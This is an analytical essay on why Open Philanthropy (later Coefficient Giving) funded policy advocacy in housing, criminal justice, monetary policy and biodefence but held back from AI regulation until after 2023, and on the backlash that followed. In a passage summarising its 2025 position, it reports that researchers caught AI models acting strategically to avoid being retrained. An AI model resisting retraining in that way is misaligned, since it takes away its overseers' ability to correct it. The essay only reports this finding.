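The panel's main ideas were about organising the government better, not restricting private companies. Open Philanthropy was more tentative about dual-use research, which people could use either to prevent harm or to cause it, such as experiments that make a virus more contagious. It worried that many countries lacked adequate safeguards and saw little international agreement on how to govern such work. It gave the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine $452,545 to organise an international meeting where scientists, officials and policy experts would compare existing approaches and discuss what to do. Open Philanthropy described influencing policy as a longer-term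 goal.

Within its pandemic programme, Open Philanthropy paid for advocacy when it was confident that nearly any likely recommendation would help, and for discussion when experts disagreed about what the rules should be. Its treatment of dual-use research closely resembles its early work on AI.

### Could government be moved?

Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of American politics but funded policy work. In 2014 Karnofsky described federal politics as "deeply dysfunctional" in the same post that proposed Open Philanthropy's first policy causes. He had also collected stories of foundations that had changed policy after long efforts, some lasting more than ten years. In one, which he noted in 2013, Atlantic Philanthropies was said to have helped lay the groundwork for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

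Staff also doubted they could predict which policies could pass. Open Philanthropy was "wary of putting too much emphasis" on tractability when choosing policy causes, since some reforms had looked impossible and then happened quickly. It therefore had little reason to reject AI just because Congress wasn't interested yet.

Open Philanthropy may have trusted state governments but not Washington. It considered a cause easier when advocates could work at state or local level, and immigration harder because only the federal government could act. Housing and criminal justice had campaigns in the states, while immigration money went mainly to think tanks, legal help and small migration projects. AI policy was also largely a federal matter, and the money for it went to similar kinds of organisation. This pattern is the best evidence that the prospects for political change affected what Open Philanthropy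 funded.

But the biodefence panel lobbied the federal government, and Fed Up was trying to influence a federal institution that staff thought would probably ignore it. Open Philanthropy was also spending far more on advice to federal officials about AI than on either of those efforts. The $100 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology would have made little sense if it had thought those officials incapable of acting. Doubts about the federal government may have made an AI campaign less attractive, but they can't explain most of the difference.

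### Removing rules and adding them

Housing reformers wanted to lift limits on building, immigration reformers wanted to lift limits on movement, and criminal justice reformers mostly wanted less punishment. A funder who disliked regulation could have supported all three causes and still opposed new rules for AI.

Some of the leaders did lean this way. Karnofsky hoped eventually to strengthen a political platform that valued both economic efficiency and help for people everywhere. Muehlhauser wrote in a 2023 post that the United States "generally over-regulates".

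The domestic grants fit this explanation less neatly than they first appear to. Housing advocates won state laws that ordered cities to approve projects, and then sued cities that refused. Fed Up wanted the Federal Reserve, a government institution, to do more to increase employment. Fed Up is an imperfect counterexample, because the Fed has to set some interest rate, and a lower one doesn't forbid anybody from doing anything. Before choosing its causes, Open Philanthropy also considered working on alcohol, where reformers usually propose higher taxes or tighter limits on sales. Its *Writeups for Nov. 10 meeting*, a set of papers for a 2014 gathering, includes a session on alcohol policy alongside land use and immigration.

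Open Philanthropy can't have had a general rule against funding campaigns for regulation. It was the largest contributor to the campaign for Proposition 12, which imposed costly requirements on private businesses.

A dislike of regulation could still have had a subtler effect by making staff demand better evidence before they supported a new rule. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) follows his remark about over-regulation with an argument for "ambitious and thoughtful" regulation of AI. He thought the usual presumption against regulation should be set aside when half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He supported rules such as licences for the most advanced models, which shows that a general preference for fewer rules could be overcome.

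Open Philanthropy may instead have been reluctant to restrict science and new technology in particular. Karnofsky believed that technological progress had been highly beneficial overall, and expected the same of AI. Few people think keeping hens in cages is similarly beneficial, so this reluctance need not extend to restricting cages. The pandemic programme would be the best test of this explanation. Open Philanthropy campaigned for better government preparation, but on rules for researchers, it funded only a meeting. This could reflect a reluctance to restrict science, but it could also mean that Open Philanthropy didn't yet know which restrictions would work.

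A later grant offers some evidence against the idea. Open Philanthropy recommended $7.8 million over three years for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, to reduce biological risks. The aims included stronger international controls on biological weapons and safeguards for gene synthesis, the business of making DNA to order. But Open Philanthropy made the grant after December 2021, so it is weak evidence about the years when staff were first forming their views on AI.

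### Knowing which way to push

Open Philanthropy often funded campaigns without choosing a particular policy. It let criminal justice groups set their own priorities, supported housing reform before deciding which laws to change, and gave money to the biodefence panel before seeing its recommendations. It did have a general goal in each case. More homes, fewer prisoners and better preparation for outbreaks would probably be improvements, so staff could leave the details to people who knew the politics.

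They had no such direction in AI. Muehlhauser didn't know whether faster progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely, and his opinion of particular policies could change quickly. In the spring of 2022 he weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and public money for AI research. A year later he weakly expected both to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, and he added that more analysis might change his mind again. If he had funded a campaign for those subsidies in 2022, he might have opposed it a year later.

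Two ideas that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2014 suggest that it applied similar reasoning to domestic policy. One was reform of American democracy. Karnofsky thought the problem was enormous, and the Hewlett Foundation, a large California funder, was preparing to work on it. But after reading Hewlett's broad list of possible reforms, he was unsure what they would achieve even if advocates won them. He wrote that past attempts to fix the political system "haven't clearly done more good than harm."

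The other idea was to push the US government to spend foreign aid where it would help people most. This should have appealed to Karnofsky, who had a background in finding cost-effective charities and a good idea of what better spending would look like. But he feared that criticizing how the government spent aid would weaken efforts to protect the total budget. Two years later he had a similar fear about AI, that publicity might turn researchers against safety work.

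Other funders were already involved in both causes, which also made Karnofsky less interested. But these decisions make it harder to argue that he invented a special objection for AI, because he was already worried that campaigns could do harm, either by succeeding or simply by taking place.

Monetary policy fits this explanation least well. Staff had only modest confidence in Fed Up's direction at first, and less by the 2018 renewal, but a mistake by the Fed would probably have been small and easy to reverse. In AI, they had no clear direction, and nothing comparable limited the damage a mistake could do. If Open Philanthropy had refused to fund anything uncertain, it would not have funded Fed Up, so the likely size of a mistake must have mattered too.

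### Advocates ready to take the money

In most of the fields where Open Philanthropy funded campaigns, someone had already started or planned one, as with Fed Up. The biodefence panel had held two of its four meetings and would have had to pause without more money. By February 2015 it had raised only about $125,000, and all its early funding came from the biodefence industry.

Open Philanthropy had much less advocacy to fund in AI. The 2015 report listed possible grants for technical research, for the study of law, ethics, economics and policy, and for related education, but none for a campaign. Five years later, Open Philanthropy still found that few people working on AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. It thought this understandable, since the subject was speculative and beyond most organisations' planning horizon.

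The shortage was real, but Open Philanthropy regularly helped create organisations that it thought were missing. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner described this as a deliberate part of its grantmaking. Staff compared the organisations that existed in a field with the ones they thought it needed, and looked for ways to fill the gaps. California YIMBY was new when it got its first grant. In AI, Open Philanthropy put $55 million into launching a think tank. Redwood Research, the technical safety group, also depended on philanthropy. Ben Smith of the news site Semafor asked Berger whether groups like it would exist otherwise, and Berger said this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

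So the shortage of advocates resulted partly from what Open Philanthropy chose to build. It could have hired an experienced lobbyist to start a campaign for AI rules, just as it backed Jason Matheny to start a think tank. Its public statements may also have discouraged proposals, because few campaigners would spend weeks asking for money from a funder that had called their goal premature. The shortage can explain why an AI campaign would have started slowly and taken a lot of staff time, but not why Open Philanthropy built other kinds of AI organisation first.

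The state of research in each field helps explain that choice. Staff considered monetary policy "very crowded with academics" but short of advocates, and housing had a similar imbalance. AI had little research or advocacy. A funder who wanted to fill the most important gap in each field could reasonably pay for advocates in monetary policy and housing, and for researchers in AI.

### Who made the decisions

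Different staff ran these programmes. Berger investigated the main housing and immigration grants and most of the grants for Fed Up. Chloe Cockburn led criminal justice and Bollard led farm animal welfare. Howie Lempel, Jaime Yassif and later Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated the biodefence grants. Karnofsky set out the early case for working on AI, Dewey worked on the technical side, and Muehlhauser later led AI governance.

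Open Philanthropy's choice of staff probably influenced its methods. Toner explained that in established fields it tried to hire specialists who already had knowledge and contacts, such as Cockburn and Bollard. A specialist in criminal justice or farm animal welfare would know many campaigners. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and had been a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to make advanced AI safe. Someone with that background would know more researchers than lobbyists.

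But these staff members didn't have independent budgets, because Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve their grants. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *Projects, People and Processes* that the two wanted programme officers who would decide as they themselves would with more time and expertise. They wanted to understand at least half of a portfolio well and be excited about it. Another 40% could be grants that they thought might look very exciting if they knew more. The programme officer could decide on the last 10% alone, "as long as the downside risks are manageable."

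A programme officer who believed in AI advocacy could in principle have used that last 10% for a small campaign. But the condition about downside risks would have been a serious obstacle, because Karnofsky's main objection to AI advocacy was that it could backfire.

Berger was involved in the other programmes too. According to Open Philanthropy, he led the original search for focus areas and hired and trained the people who ran them. Karnofsky made both the early case for policy philanthropy and the case against early AI rules, which is even harder to explain by a simple division between people who liked politics and people who didn't. Most of the difference between the programmes must therefore come from how he saw the fields.

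The AI safety researchers who remembered political work as futile controlled neither budget, but they could have influenced the people who did. In 2016 Karnofsky acknowledged that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest technical advisers and other effective altruists reinforcing their views. He worried about overestimating the importance of AI, but the same people could also have reinforced doubts about campaigning.

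The donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, also had their own views. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Berger said Good Ventures was now willing to consider a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy, which implies that it had been more restrictive before. The comment probably concerns the years after 2023. There is no comparable evidence that they blocked AI campaigns before then.

### The cases side by side

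The table includes reform of American democracy because Open Philanthropy considered this domestic cause and declined it. The judgements about confidence are interpretations of what staff published.

| Cause | Was government likely to act? | Would it mean new restrictions? | Was the direction clear? | Were advocates ready? | Who led or assessed it? | Did Open Philanthropy fund campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
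| Housing | Yes, in some states | Mostly fewer, though new duties for cities | Yes | A few small groups | Berger | Yes |
| Criminal justice | Yes, in many states | Mostly fewer | Yes | Yes | Cockburn | Yes |
| Immigration | Not for several years | Fewer | Yes | Mostly think tanks and legal groups | Berger | Little |
| Monetary policy | Only a slim chance | No, but more active government | Only partly | Yes, one campaign | Berger | Yes |
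| Farm animals | Staff gave no odds for Proposition 12 | Yes | Mostly, despite some dissent | Yes | Bollard | Yes |
| Pandemic preparedness | Possible but uncertain | Mainly new duties for government | Yes, except on dual-use research | Yes, one panel | Lempel, Yassif, Snyder-Beattie | Yes |
| Democracy reform (2014) | Not the main concern | Depended on the reform | No | Hewlett was preparing to fund the field | Karnofsky | No |
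| AI, to 2022 | Not the main stated concern | Yes, for regulation | No, with a few exceptions | Few | Karnofsky, Dewey, Muehlhauser | No |

Only the column on direction comes close to matching the last column. Open Philanthropy stayed out of both causes in which it saw no clear direction, and paid for campaigns in most of the others. The main exception is immigration, where the direction was clear but Open Philanthropy paid for little campaigning. The obvious reason is the poor prospects in Congress. The availability of advocates matches less well. Housing had few advocates when Open Philanthropy arrived, so it paid to build new groups. It stayed out of democracy reform even though a major foundation was about to fund work there.

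### How much the comparison can show

These eight cases are much weaker evidence than the same choices by eight independent foundations would be, because they all come from one funder and the same few people approved most of the grants. Those people also applied lessons from one programme to the next. For example, success with criminal justice in state capitals encouraged them to fund California YIMBY.

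The differences also tend to occur together. When experts agree on what would help, campaigners have something to organise around, and a funder can hire somebody who already knows those campaigners. Transformative AI didn't exist yet, which made it hard to choose a policy, attract advocates or measure results. This makes it difficult to say how much each problem would have mattered by itself.

AI is also the only full programme in the table without a campaign, so anything unique to AI will seem to explain the result. For example, Open Philanthropy needed the help of AI researchers, but it could support Proposition 12 without the goodwill of egg producers. The comparison can't show whether this mattered more or less than not knowing which rules would help. The nearest parallel is dual-use research, where a funder would also want scientists' cooperation. Open Philanthropy invited the scientists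 to a meeting, but there was no agreed policy there either, so this case can't separate the two reasons.

Democracy reform avoids part of this problem because it involved neither new technology nor AI researchers. But the comparison rests on one decision from 2014, and Hewlett's plans gave Karnofsky another reason to spend money elsewhere.

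## What changed in AI policy funding after 2023

On 17 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Muehlhauser published twelve policies that he thought would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. He quoted his earlier warning that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help, and wrote that much had changed since.

| Area | Muehlhauser's ideas |
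|---|---|
| Chips | Require security features in the most advanced chips. Track those chips, and require a licence to gather them in large clusters. Make it possible to shut down a large cluster quickly |
| The most advanced, or "frontier", models | Control their export. Require a licence to develop them. Set strict rules to protect them from theft. Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor |
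| Research | Pay for specific kinds of work on understanding AI systems and making them safe. Pay for better defensive cybersecurity |
| Companies' duties and rights | Make companies report certain incidents. Clarify when they are liable for harm. Let them cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law |

Several of these ideas avoid objections that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had raised earlier. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that rules would hold back useful and mostly harmless systems. Muehlhauser suggested defining frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold such as the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023, so that rules for these models would leave nearly every other AI developer alone. In 2020 he had worried that strict American rules might shift AI development to less careful countries. But the United States had since restricted exports of advanced chips,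 and he now thought it could act first on other rules too and then persuade influential countries to join.

He still hadn't decided whether slower AI progress would be good. He cared more about being able to slow AI down in a later, more dangerous period than about slowing it immediately. A government that knows where the chips are can restrict AI if it needs to, so the case for tracking them depends less on whether slower progress is good.

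Muehlhauser usually disliked regulation, but the risk of extinction had persuaded him to make a narrow exception. Most of the new duties would apply only to companies with the most advanced models or very large stocks of chips.

Muehlhauser presented the list tentatively, as his own opinion rather than Open Philanthropy's. He wrote that any of the ideas might turn out to do harm and that many experts opposed each one. None was ready to become law. Open Philanthropy had also chosen housing before there was an agreed bill, but economists at least agreed that cities should allow more homes. Muehlhauser still asked readers with useful skills, contacts or money to get in touch if they might want to develop or advocate these ideas, whereas seven years earlier Karnofsky had been willing to pay for arguments against regulation.

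### Where the money went

The first large AI policy grants after ChatGPT looked much like the earlier ones. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave RAND another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

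Open Philanthropy then funded some AI policy advocacy. Besides the 2023 grant to the Center for AI Safety, it supported advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy analyst Sam Hammond. Staff chose them for their record of explaining policy to important audiences and their grasp of the technical problems. In this, they are more like the experts who briefed senators about Soviet warheads than like California YIMBY.

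According to Berger, the AI governance team published its first open call for proposals in 2024, covering six subjects. The call followed years of statements that regulation was premature. For a round that closed in January 2026, *Request for Proposals* listed typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. Applicants could seek money for research, training or an organisation's general costs, in areas such as law, policy and international coordination. The funder expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026, according to text from the call copied by Granted AI, a grant-listing website.

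Research continued to attract large grants. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between April 2025 and October 2026 for Epoch's work measuring and forecasting AI progress. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a technical safety group, runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving's staff also sped up grantmaking in 2026 and encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

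Nobody outside the organisation can say how much of the new money paid for advocacy, because the public grants database generally leaves out grants that staff recommend to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they supplied more than $200 million in 2025. The database may be especially likely to omit advocacy grants, because staff sometimes took policy grants to other donors when Good Ventures wasn't the right fit. The later records are therefore a less reliable guide to what the organisation started funding than the records before 2023 are to what it avoided.

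### Open Philanthropy's position in 2025

Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, set out its new position in 2025 in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They wrote that the early money had gone to research, new institutions and training because of Muehlhauser's earlier uncertainty. They then described what had changed. AI had advanced quickly, and spending on AI data centres had passed $200 billion in 2024, up nearly tenfold since 2015. The heads of leading AI companies now said that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority. Researchers had caught AI models acting strategically to avoid being retrained, so some of the danger could now be studied through experiments. Governments, especially the American and Chinese ones, had begun competing over AI.

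The work Berger and Oehlsen considered valuable included proposals to make large AI developers adopt certain safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It also included journalism about AI and efforts to build "broad public awareness" of its risks. In 2016, Karnofsky had treated both regulation and publicity as dangers. But Berger and Oehlsen had funded only some of the work they listed and didn't say which, so the mention of SB 53 is evidence that they approved of the bill, but not that they funded a campaign for it.

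They thought many rules aimed at smaller harms were too restrictive, and they were usually sceptical of any that wouldn't reduce the worst risks. They also insisted on keeping the work bipartisan, because of how policy gets made in Washington. By contrast, in criminal justice Open Philanthropy had funded groups on the left and the right but had also recommended that Tuna pay to help elect particular prosecutors.

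Good Ventures made it harder for Open Philanthropy to be bipartisan. It had told staff that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy, though one staff member called the limits fuzzy and thought they might shift. In late 2024 staff said they could find other donors for that work but lacked good proposals. A critic doubted this and thought Good Ventures' reluctance was discouraging people from starting conservative groups at all, which would help explain the shortage of proposals.

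### The backlash

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had taken over the fellowship that Open Philanthropy began in 2022. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation, and for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. Fortune (2023) wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington."

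Muehlhauser's list also included licences. In the month he published it, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, sent several people a detailed licensing proposal, asked them to keep it off the public internet, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND said Open Philanthropy's money did not influence its recommendations. Even if that is right, people at a think tank Open Philanthropy funded were by then asking Congress for a particular rule, which is much closer to advocacy than holding a seminar for legislative aides.

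The critics in Politico's report feared the licensing rule would do harm. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Raji also expected that only a few companies could cope with licensing, which would entrench them. Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

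Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would cost the richest companies most and spare start-ups. He also said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from the investment into philanthropy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." Clark's opposition makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy was just doing what Anthropic wanted. But Raji raised a serious objection about whether the policy would help or hurt, the same question that had troubled Muehlhauser in 2020.

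A more powerful opposition formed within the AI industry. Berger called 2024 a disappointing year for policy. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, and the Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful law. Meanwhile, opponents of safety rules had built an organised lobby. Berger admitted that he hadn't predicted "this degree of countermobilization", although in 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff had listed a stronger opposing campaign among the risks of Fed Up. He thought the money at stake easily explained some of the opposition, but he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. The first version of the California bill, for example, had mobilised at least some thoughtful opponents.

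In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it had $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups for that year's elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so it isn't the budget of a single campaign against regulation, but the homeowners who fought housing reform had no comparable funding.

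Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Trump administration officials also attacked effective altruism while arguing against AI rules. Some of the hostile social media posts were about effective altruists who favour open borders, so a funder with an immigration programme may struggle to keep its AI work separate from its other causes. Conservative reporters also investigated the funding. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the Horizon fellows again, and Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traced support for groups that warn about AI.

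The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In October 2026 Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described committees that favour AI safety as a major source of election money, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported the same trend. Other donors can pay for such committees, so their growth is weak evidence about Coefficient Giving's own grants.

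Karnofsky had feared that publicity about AI would bring hasty laws and turn AI researchers against safety work. Instead, Congress passed very little, and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio moved into safety themselves. He was right that advocacy could provoke a reaction, but the hostility came mostly from investors, executives and politicians.

Years of avoiding public campaigns hadn't kept AI safety out of party politics. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht argued in 2025 that safety advocates had succeeded in 2023 because they were the first experts to brief politicians who knew little about AI. Those politicians were soon better informed, and many Republicans came to see safety as one of Joe Biden's regulatory projects. Because the movement had courted elites, it had few voters who would make AI a priority. On this view, quiet advice also carried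 a political risk that Karnofsky's warnings about publicity didn't cover. Leicht didn't recommend a mass campaign, though, and thought the few attempts to reach the public had mostly backfired or come from fringe groups.

### The argument over research and advocacy

Some advocates thought Open Philanthropy had barely changed. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, wrote a model AI bill and lobbied Congress for it. The group had stopped work by June 2025, after Open Philanthropy and four other AI safety funders declined to support it. Its former head responded with a long critique of the funders, estimating that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and arguing that it needed three advocates for every researcher. The former head wrote that researchers already understood why companies might release dangerous models and had perhaps a dozen good ideas for changing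 that, but hardly anyone was turning those ideas into bills and getting legislators to vote for them.

The critique answered Muehlhauser's doubts directly. Its author accepted that deep uncertainty was reasonable at the beginning of a field, but not in 2025, and not about modest rules such as requiring a company to consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. A strict version would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. If each life is valued at $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion.

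That calculation holds only if the law lowers the risk, so the argument depends on the author's reasons for thinking the rules wouldn't backfire. Some of those reasons are good. Technology companies pay a great deal to stay in Silicon Valley and would be unlikely to move their researchers abroad to escape an audit. A commenter replied that new data centres could go elsewhere even if the companies stayed. The author also saw no benefit in waiting for the technology to stabilise, because it was likely to change even faster later.

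Open Philanthropy had turned the group down for more practical reasons. Staff praised its thinking on policy but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. They also told the group that money for 501(c)(4) organisations was scarce because of "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment", so such organisations faced an "especially high bar". California YIMBY had the same tax treatment, but the sensitivities may have been greater for AI, especially after the press coverage of 2023.

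In a separate exchange with critics, an Open Philanthropy staff member said its strategy was quite favourable to communications and advocacy, but that it had taken a while to get people with enough time to understand those opportunities and begin funding them. In a recent hiring round, Open Philanthropy had listed US policy advocacy as a specialism of interest. The staff member also thought advocates had to be skilled, because bad arguments could win quick victories but damage the field's credibility.

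In late 2024 staff also argued that one funder can't do everything, that some groups would be better off with donors who had no links to AI companies, and that a refusal didn't mean staff thought the work was worthless. These points are fair, but they are less convincing from the largest funder in the field, because a group whose work Good Ventures won't fund may have nowhere else to get a comparable sum.

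Staff also pointed out that their AI grantees often disagreed, and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy's housing grantees, by contrast, all wanted more homes. Funding both sides of an argument makes sense for a funder that isn't sure who is right, and staff said this kind of uncertainty was why most of their AI money still went to training people and producing basic knowledge. The critics therefore had a point about the balance of spending, but whether that balance was a mistake depends on how much doubt was still reasonable by then.

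### What the timing supports

At nearly the same time, people in AI governance developed clearer goals, the public began paying attention, AI systems became much stronger, and Open Philanthropy began hiring more staff.

Public attention clearly affected when staff spoke up. Muehlhauser published his ideas partly because so many people had been asking him for some. But the main reason for funding AI policy work was more likely a lasting change in what staff believed about AI than a welcoming political climate. Politicians lost interest in safety in 2024 and opposition grew, yet Open Philanthropy opened its first call for proposals that year and was publicly supporting particular bills in 2025.

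Clearer goals emerged early enough to help explain the change. The people surveyed in late 2022 already tended to agree on many policies, and Muehlhauser published his list of policy ideas before most of the known advocacy grants. Yet he called the ideas tentative, and a year and a half later his colleagues still described a lot of uncertainty. Open Philanthropy seems to have started funding some advocacy while it still had doubts, which suggests that it had become willing to accept more uncertainty.

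Stronger AI systems would explain that willingness, since Karnofsky's case for waiting relied on dangerous systems being far off. Better systems also made it easier to say what a law should cover. In 2016 a legislator could only have guessed what a dangerous AI system would look like, but by 2023 Muehlhauser could describe one by the computing power needed to train it. The same advances produced ChatGPT, which drew the public's attention. These explanations are compatible, since progress in AI probably caused much of the new clarity and the attention.

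The shortage of staff slowed spending regardless of whether a policy might do harm. In his March 2025 review, Berger admitted that grants for technical safety research had also grown too slowly, reaching roughly $50 million in 2024. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, disappointment with earlier results, and his team's slowness to see how better AI had changed the prospects for this research. Doubt about which laws to support can't have caused that delay, so some of the delay in AI policy funding would probably have happened even if everyone had agreed on a bill. But a lack of staff doesn't explain why Karnofsky called regulation harmful.

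The change in leadership is harder to rule out as a cause. Berger, who had made the first housing grants, became sole chief executive three months after Muehlhauser's list appeared, and Karnofsky left the following spring. Perhaps a leader with more experience of campaigns was readier to fund them. But other funders were moving in the same direction. Longview, which also advises donors on AI risk and directed more than $50 million in 2025, named US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities it had supported that year. Its leaders were different, but they had seen the same advances in AI and the same public reaction, so the comparison can't show whether the advances or the reaction mattered more.
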